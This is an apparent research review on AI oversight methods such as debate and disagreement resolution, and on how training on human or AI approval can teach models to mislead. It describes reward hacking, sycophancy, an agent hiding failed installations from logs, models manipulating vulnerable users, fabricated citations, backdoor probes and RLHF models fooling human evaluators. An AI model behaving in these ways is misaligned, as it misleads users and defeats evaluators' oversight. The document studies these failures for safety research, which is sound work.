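When the study's participants said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% of the answers and were correct 67% of the time. They seem to have treated clear reasoning as a sign that the answer was right, which made them too willing to accept it.

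Seeing arguments for both sides may also make people who already know the answer less accurate. Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 62% when they saw both sides. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 47% correctly with the answer alone and 64% with both sides. The groups were small, but the results are consistent with arguments making up for knowledge a judge lacks and interfering with knowledge a judge already has.

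A live opponent seems to reduce judges' overconfidence without removing it. Khan and colleagues found that human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better with debate than with consultancy. Debate also led to fewer errors among verdicts above any confidence level the researchers chose. Michael and colleagues' judges were fairly well calibrated overall but still overconfident in their most confident verdicts. Both studies used questions about stories, where an opponent could settle the matter with a quotation, so the results may not carry over to problems where judges can't follow the arguments.

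### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang and colleagues argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to settle a dispute between stronger experts. In their method, disagreement resolution, two AI advisers start with different answers and try to find out together which is right. In each round, both look for the crux, a specific claim or step that explains why they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

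The tests used 620 hard multiple-choice questions from three collections, including GPQA. On each question, two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker models acted as judges, and no people took part.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
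| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Both advisers' separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers, and worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. This is strong evidence that debate can fail when the judge lacks skill, but much weaker evidence for the new method. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution also did worse than two independent arguments. On average, it did slightly worse than always taking the better adviser's answer, and a developer could often tell from earlier tests which adviser was better.

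A simple calculation explains when each method works. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. Let *T* be the share of questions on which the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer, and *D* the share on which they still disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer and otherwise picks one of the two sides, then

accuracy with debate = *q*

accuracy with disagreement resolution = *T* + *D* × *q*.

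The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, so *D* was close to zero and accuracy depended almost entirely on *T*. A weak judge with *q* near 50% gains if the advisers usually agree on the truth. A judge who picks the right side 70% of the time would do better with a debate unless *T* is also about 70% or higher. Jiang and colleagues saw this pattern when they used stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude. The new method led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones.

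The judges accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so they caught almost none of the advisers' joint mistakes. Nearly all of the method's errors came from advisers agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The high accuracy is therefore better evidence of how well two models correct each other than of how well a weaker judge can supervise them. It also depends on both advisers trying to find the truth, as the researchers assume. They say that a dishonest adviser could defeat either method.

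Errors that both advisers make from the start are a bigger problem, because the experiment left them out. Suppose two advisers answer 1,000 questions. They give the same answer to 700, and 70 of those answers are wrong. They disagree on the other 300, and one of them is right each time. If better discussion raises the judge's accuracy on the 300 from 50% to 62%, it prevents 36 errors. The 70 shared errors remain, and they look like the safest answers because two strong advisers gave them independently.

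Choosing advisers from different companies may reduce these errors, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that frontier models from different companies still made many of the same mistakes when acting as judges. Debate is a better remedy, since researchers can tell one adviser to attack an answer even if both believe it. Michael, Khan and their colleagues assigned sides this way, but they also made sure that one side was right, so their judges never had to choose between two wrong answers. When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can't make sure that an adviser defends it. They can only tell an adviser to look for flaws, and it may miss the same ones as the model that wrote the answer. To find out how often attacks expose shared errors, researchers would have to run debates on questions to which both advisers had given the same wrong answer.

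## Why training on approval can teach a model to mislead

Critiques and debates help a judge evaluate existing outputs, but in training the judge's verdicts also shape later outputs. If judges keep missing the same kind of fault, a model trained on their approval may learn to produce more of it, and approval can rise while correctness falls. This argument has four premises.

1. Evaluators make systematic errors, so some kinds of wrong output regularly win approval.
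2. Training rewards approval.
3. Optimisation finds outputs that exploit those errors.
4. Outputs that fool the reward model also fool people.

If all four are true, a model can become more misleading even though nobody wanted it to and the model has no plan to deceive. If only the last is false, training can still make the model worse, but people will notice.

### Errors with a pattern

A model can only learn to exploit evaluators' errors that follow a pattern. For instance, the students in Wen and colleagues' study seldom tested programs on large inputs.

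Missing information also produces systematic errors. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when people judge an AI agent by a log that doesn't record everything it did. In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. It can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

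Having both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11 points to the user, and the drivers alone are worth 1. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4, and a hidden failure to −4 − *r*, where *r* is how much the user minds the concealment. An evaluator who sees only the entry for the drivers suspects a hidden failure with probability *q*, and so values what happened at

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *q*(5 + *r*).

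Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when this value is above −4, that is, when *q* is below 5 / (5 + *r*).

Suppose that *r* is 1, that the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, and that the installation works 80% of the time.

| What the agent does | Average value in the evaluator's eyes | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any failure | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 8.4 | 7.8 |
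| Stops after the drivers | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Training on this evaluator's judgments teaches the agent to hide failures. Preventing this would require the evaluator's suspicion to be above 83%, or 100% if the user minded the failure but not the concealment.

Too much suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 90% and CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because trying CUDA is worth −1 on average. But to this evaluator, stopping looks like −4.4, so training teaches the agent to try CUDA anyway and show the failures. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to avoid looking bad. They call the opposite problem deceptive inflation, where the agent gains approval by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Suppose what happened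 fully determines what the evaluator sees, and an agent is best in the evaluator's eyes but not in truth. They prove that this agent must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly best agent that the evaluator rates lower. "Deceptive" here refers only to the effect on the evaluator, whatever the agent intends.

Evaluators are unlikely to adapt fully to an agent that hides failures, because they would need to know how often it does so to discount short logs by the right amount. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner with full knowledge of the agent's behaviour would introduce no bias, but they consider this unrealistic. Evaluators are especially unlikely to have such knowledge during training, when the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

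A stronger objection is that a capable model may not learn its raters' errors. Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes, possibly because doing the task properly is a simpler pattern than reproducing all the raters' mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that some errors are also simple patterns. "Agree with the user" is a very easy rule to learn, so if raters like agreement, a model is unlikely to correct for it.

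### Approval from annotators and from users

Standard RLHF rewards approval. The main objection to the argument that this can teach a model to mislead is that RLHF is now only one part of training, and the argument doesn't apply where a program can reliably check the answer. Where an AI judge replaces people, the model learns to win the judge's approval, and the judge also makes errors.

It also matters whose approval a developer uses. Paid annotators follow instructions, usually judge answers to other people's questions, and gain nothing from those answers. Users rate their own conversations, often by clicking a thumbs-up button. They know better than an annotator what they wanted, but they may reward a model for flattering them. They may also see less of the model's work. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on, and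 that OpenAI's privacy policy allows training on such ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users, and a panel of trained annotators might never contain one.

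Users also tend to rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in *RLHS* (2025) with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer knew only what the assistant said. A language model played the customer, who bought one product or none and then rated the service. The true value of the advice was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

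During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction kept rising while the true value fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer a likely outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. When they trained on these ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together.

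In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an account in which OpenAI attributes such a change to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. This explanation fits the argument, but it comes from the company that made the mistake, not from a controlled experiment. Testing it would require training the same model with and without those signals.

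### How optimisation finds the errors

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality would have taken too many human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

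They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the small model's score kept climbing, while true quality first rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the change in true quality *R*:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

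Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers away from those the original model would give. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α / 2β and falls back to its starting level at *d* = α / β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, quality would peak at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that would raise the reward model's scores but lower the quality.

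Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That result uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

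One result goes against the idea that more able models exploit their evaluators more. When Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and the gap between the reward model's score and actual quality was nearly the same. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was able enough to manipulate the reward model strategically. Their formulas may not hold for a model that can do so.

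These curves don't show which errors a model will exploit. Shapira and colleagues work this out for sycophancy. They consider questions in which the user has revealed a false belief, and assume that training makes each answer more likely in proportion to *e* raised to the power of (optimisation strength × reward). In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user earn one reward and all answers that correct them earn another. Then

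new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(strength × reward gap),

where the reward gap is how much more an agreeing answer earns. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher. At strength 2 it will agree 54% of the time, and at strength 4 it will agree 76% of the time. So even a slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect if optimisation is strong. In contrast, a model that never agrees with false beliefs before training has nothing to amplify.

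Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so the average gap does not reliably predict whether sycophancy will increase under strong optimisation. Agreeing answers may earn less on average and still come to dominate if a few earn exceptionally high rewards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the simple case, the penalty would equal the half-point gap. Applying it requires a developer to know when a user is wrong, which is hardest where help is most needed. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and affected behaviour in every setup.

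A developer could avoid much of this by stopping training before quality peaks. But finding the peak requires ground truth, and developers use human approval mainly where they have no ground truth. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early.

Quality improves only slowly as ratings are added. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the best attainable quality grows with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in *M* that raises √log *M* by only 40%. The formula fitted well, though log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

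A more basic objection is that a model can become more misleading during training for reasons other than the reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of citations that were fabricated rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training, which include training on preferences, to 56.7% after them. A simple preference model that saw only the surface features of citations scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time, because they cited more.

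However, Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Obedience could also explain the results, because a model that has learned to follow requests will produce sources when asked, including ones it doesn't know. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed the reward during training. The experiments by Gao and by Liang and their colleagues did control the training signal. They are much stronger evidence that optimisation exploits errors, but only errors made by models.

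### Training with an opponent or a stricter evaluator

If training exploits a judge's errors, it may help to train a second player to expose them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes that rejected the solution. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

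The baseline followed the pattern in the argument. Its reward went up while its accuracy went down, and the judge became steadily worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

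of the gap. The two-point gain understates the practical benefit, because the baseline reached 72.6% only briefly and a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop. On the other hand, debate training moved more slowly by design. The researchers cut its learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from that, although it is a less likely explanation for the higher peak.

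The critic is also rewarded for convincing the judge and can exploit the judge's errors. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this.

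Harris and colleagues leave the flawed feedback as it is and describe it to the model. In their main test, a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Each training example had a label stating this suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen, to get the behaviour that a strict evaluator would reward.

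| | False approvals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

The large variation in the last row comes from three of the nine training runs, in which the model kept agreeing with users. False approvals and accuracy add up to exactly 100% for the untrained model, so the false approvals appear to be a share of all answers, not just the wrong sums. If half the sums were wrong, labels reduced the share of wrong sums that the model approved from about 96% to 43%. These approvals are the trained model's judgments of a user's work, so they don't measure how often an evaluator approves the model's own errors.

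The method relies on the model being able to find the right answer, which is easy for one-digit sums. It also needs labels that correctly describe each evaluator's weakness, but a developer who knew exactly how suggestible each rater was could correct the ratings directly. Harris and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and in another of them the method only partly prevented political bias. The model gave even-handed answers 82% of the time before training on politically slanted articles, 65% after training with labels, and 50% after training without them.

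### Whether the exploits work on people

All the controlled training experiments described so far used a model in place of the human evaluator. This is a reasonable way to test whether optimisation finds errors, but it can't show that the resulting outputs mislead people.

An output can earn too high a reward for two reasons. The reward model may have failed to learn what raters want, so that it gives a high score to an answer they would reject, such as one that is absurdly long. Or it may have learned exactly what raters want, including their mistakes. Only outputs that exploit the raters' mistakes will fool people, or at least people who judge under the same conditions. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments capture only the first kind of error, where the reward model fails to match its labels, and they name the omission of labellers' mistakes as the main limitation of the work.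 Lang and colleagues' theory covers only the second kind, because it assumes that the reward model has learned the evaluator's judgments perfectly. Any output the reward model overrates is therefore one the evaluator overrates too.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality, so training smaller reward models on more comparisons brought them closer to it. When people make the comparisons, more data brings a reward model closer to the raters' judgments. Crude exploits that people would notice should then become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining exploits should be outputs that people also misjudge. If so, the fourth premise will become more accurate as reward models improve.

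Research on sycophancy has the same gap. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure it. They commonly give the model an invented description of the user, ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, or plant misleading words in a question, then check whether the answer changes. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive the result. Only one used human raters, who judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling what such studies measure "agreeableness bias" unless the studies also test people's reactions.

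The objection barely weakens the claim that training can increase agreement with false statements, because researchers can count such agreement without asking anyone. It matters more for the claim that people are deceived. The GPT-4o update gives some reason to doubt that claim, since its flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI withdrew the update. Subtler flattery might have gone unnoticed, and there would then be no record of it.

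Evidence that AI models are persuasive wouldn't show that training on approval leads them to defend wrong answers persuasively, because a model can also persuade people with true arguments.

Liang and colleagues come closer to showing the fourth premise, that training makes real people more likely to approve wrong advice. In their online study, people who used the assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome made better choices, and were more satisfied, than those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that an assistant trained to please simulated customers also gave real ones worse advice. It doesn't show that the training made real people more likely to approve that advice.

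That premise therefore has the weakest support. Earlier experiments with students, clinicians and other judges show directly that people make errors, and experiments with simulated evaluators show that optimisation can exploit a flawed judge. To test whether training on approval exploits human errors, researchers have to ask people to judge a model's outputs from before and after that training, then compare their verdicts with ground truth. Wen and colleagues did this, but others dispute what their experiment means.

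## The main experiment on misleading human evaluators, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes it better at fooling real people, even when nobody intends it. Other researchers had already made misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive people or by training one to write vulnerable code whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry, and they use "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model gets better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers even though its developers used ordinary data, prompts and rewards. They claim to have found the unintended kind in "a standard RLHF pipeline", and most of the dispute is about whether their training was standard.

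### Three training rewards

Two of the three tests used questions about QuALITY stories. The researchers cut the choices to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The third test used programming problems from APPS.

Before RLHF, the researchers trained the story model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 531 answers with arguments. They trained the programming model, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size, on about 2,100 reference programs. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train each model to earn more reward.

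The three tests used different sources of reward. The first used a reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on about 8,500 arguments about stories, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their work on debate. The second used a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from ChatbotArena, so it reflected what users like in general. The third used the rule described earlier, which rewarded a program for passing two easy tests.

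Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers. They had the story on screen but only three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. An unselected group would probably have approved even more wrong answers.

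### Where the extra approvals went

For each test, people judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote each one. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Stories, reward from story verdicts | Stories, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
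| Change in correctness | almost none | −1.8 points | almost none |
| Evaluator error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators might simply have become more generous towards everything. The figures allow a check on this. Every approved output is either right or wrong, and every evaluator error is either a wrong output approved or a right one rejected. It follows that

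change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error − change in correctness) / 2,

where each term is a share of all outputs. With the ChatbotArena reward, this comes to (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The same is true of the programs if their correctness didn't change at all. With the reward from story verdicts, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5. If training had just made all outputs more convincing, people would have approved more of the right ones too. They became worse at telling right from wrong.

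Before RLHF, the story evaluators were already wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two answers, where random guessing is wrong half the time. After RLHF with the reward from story verdicts, they did worse than random guessing.

The increases are probably too large to be chance. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions so that each test had about 100 that the model got right both before and after RLHF, and about 100 that it got wrong both times. With one verdict on each output, the margin of error for an increase in the false approval rate would be about 13 points, and the smallest increase was 18. The increases also weren't confined to a few gullible evaluators, since 71% and 76% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF in the two story tests, as did nine of the ten students. The evidence for the students as a group is weaker, because there were only ten of them and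 the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

People didn't try less hard after RLHF either. The story evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after it, and the students wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the post-RLHF programs.

### How the outputs misled people

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had convinced them. Before RLHF, the story model often invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. When asked about a text on open-access publishing, it made up studies with precise figures for the benefit to national economies, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also quoted real passages selectively and made mistakes about cause and effect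 that were harder to spot.

The programming model learned to pass simple tests like those the student evaluators wrote, although it never saw their tests in training. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the full test suite, and evaluators could see from its clear structure that it had missed a condition. The program written after RLHF passed only 33%, but evaluators couldn't follow its logic, so they wrote three tests instead, and it passed them all.

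Students often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, which is good programming but also removed the clue that students looked for first. The story model's greater consistency is similar. A small model trained on only 531 examples writes clumsy arguments, and any training that made its writing more coherent would probably make its wrong answers more convincing. The increase in false approvals therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything specifically about fooling people.

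### The control and the failed probe

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained comparison models on ground truth, rewarding the story model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People judged these models' outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the flawed rewards.

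The control is less convincing for stories than for programs. The reward for right answers did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations stayed poor and evaluators often chose "not sure", which the researchers counted as not approving. The false approval rate may therefore have stayed low because the explanations were bad, regardless of what the model had learned about the truth. With programs, which have no separate explanation, the control worked as hoped. Students became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

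Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They started from a detector, called a probe, that researchers at Anthropic had built to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on a trigger. The Anthropic researchers used the difference between the model's activity when it affirmed that it was a helpful AI and when it denied this as a direction, and scored each program by how far the activity behind it lay along that direction. For their model, a flawed program scored as more suspicious than a sound one in 99.3% of pairs. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the method and tried many settings, but on their own model even the best version did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

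"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a detector tested on intended sophistry may not work on unintended sophistry. The warning is fair, but there is a simple explanation for the detector's failure on the RLHF model. A model with a trigger switches between two kinds of behaviour, and a detector can pick up the switch. The RLHF model may have been trying to write a working program every time and sometimes failing, in which case it had no intention to mislead for the detector to find.

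### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment. They posted a first version on the online forum LessWrong in December 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR, which had published the original paper, accepted the article for its 2026 blog track. They doubt that the experiment shows how much ordinary training on annotators' judgments rewards misleading people. They don't deny that training on feedback can do this, and Carroll had also co-written the study of models that learn to manipulate simulated users.

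Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the work, and first ran its code for the story questions with the ChatbotArena reward. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But they noticed that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

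The code suggested a reason, as it cut each story to its first 482 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), while an average story has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions of each story and judge whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. Its answer was no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. No person seems to have checked these judgments, though GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

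The reward models had even less information, because they received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the story. The model usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so the only reliable way to earn more reward was to write an argument that sounded better.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention any of this, which isn't quite true. An appendix table omits the story from its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, even though that model received part of it, so readers would have had good reason to assume that the table left the story out for brevity.

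The programming test had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which removed text in 30% to 35% of cases, and also limited programs to 384 tokens. A model could learn to stay within the limit by writing dense code, which is harder for students to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

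If Wen and colleagues kept the same limits in the control, where they trained on the full test suite, the limits alone can't explain why false approvals rose so much more with the flawed reward. The control also complicates the criticism of the story tests, because the story model became more accurate when the reward was based on the right answers. If that model was still reading shortened stories, it could learn something about which answers were right, so the reward model's lack of information may have mattered more than the story model's.

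### Training with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take in more than 4,096 tokens, with the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model judged more like the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

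In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Training on story questions, ChatbotArena reward | Accuracy before and after | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New model and instructions, full stories | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and instructions, stories shortened and hidden again | stayed close to guessing | No |

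With the full story, the trained model also chose A and B about equally often. It had started out no better than guessing despite having the whole text, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mainly to limited preliminary training. The model also had to learn the new answer format, and early in training it often ran out of space before answering. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore come from learning to use the story and finish its answers. The gain still shows that a reward learned from ordinary preferences can push a model towards the truth when the truth is available to it.

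The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with their argument. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. But when they removed the information again, reward hacking, as they define it, didn't come back. Either the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it. They didn't test these two changes separately, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and they had a small academic budget. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible. That is a reasonable criticism, but it doesn't show that shortened stories caused the result.

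Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new instructions told the model that a program would compare its quotations with the story, and told the reward model not to trust any quotation the program had marked as unverified. If the program worked as the instructions describe, it made inventing quotations, one of the original model's main tactics, much less rewarding. This tool, which most human raters don't have, could explain why reward hacking did not appear even without the story.

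Much also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues count it as present only if reward rises while accuracy falls. They indicate that reward rose in all their runs, and in the last one accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen by less than two points, so the difference between "present" and "absent" is small. A model that earns more reward without becoming more accurate could still be learning to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues can't rule this out, because no human evaluators judged the model's answers.

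### The reply

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues included in the LessWrong version of their article, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a problem in order to study it. They argue that the misleading behaviour was still unintended, because nobody told the model to deceive, showed it examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving people. Many ordinary rewards can be exploited, and using one doesn't mean that a developer wants a model to exploit it.

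The reply defends the experiment's realism by saying that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford the long inputs that leading laboratories use. It also says that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer. Earlier debate experiments also hid the story from their judges.

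Wen and colleagues are right that a flawed reward doesn't make the result intended. The paper's definition distinguishes steering a model towards deception from using innocuous methods, and cutting a text to fit a memory limit isn't steering. But unusual training can also produce unintended results, and the paper described its practices as standard. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that people who cited the paper had not understood it as a model-organism study. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, cites it as evidence of a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF.

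The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. A rater who can't read a whole story can still search it for a quoted sentence, and the evaluators in the experiment had the story in front of them. The judges in the debate experiments couldn't read the story, but they had verified quotations and, in a debate, an opposing adviser. The reward models had none of this help. But the evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong answers even before RLHF, so three minutes with the text helped them little. It is realistic for a rater to have too little information to judge an answer, though having none of the text that the question is about is an extreme case.

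The reply addresses the shortened stories less fully. Training software often cuts texts, which explains how the shortening could have happened, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions when nearly nine in ten can't be answered from the text provided.

### What remains of the result

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people, so its measurements stand. Human evaluators approved far more of the wrong outputs after RLHF, including on questions the model had also got wrong before. This supports the premise with the weakest evidence so far, that outputs that exploit a flawed reward can fool both the reward model and people. The exploits worked on people even though the people had the story and the reward model didn't.

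For the story questions, both the evaluators and the model had too little information, so the result doesn't estimate how much false approvals rise in ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has the text it needs. The increase there could be much smaller, or zero.

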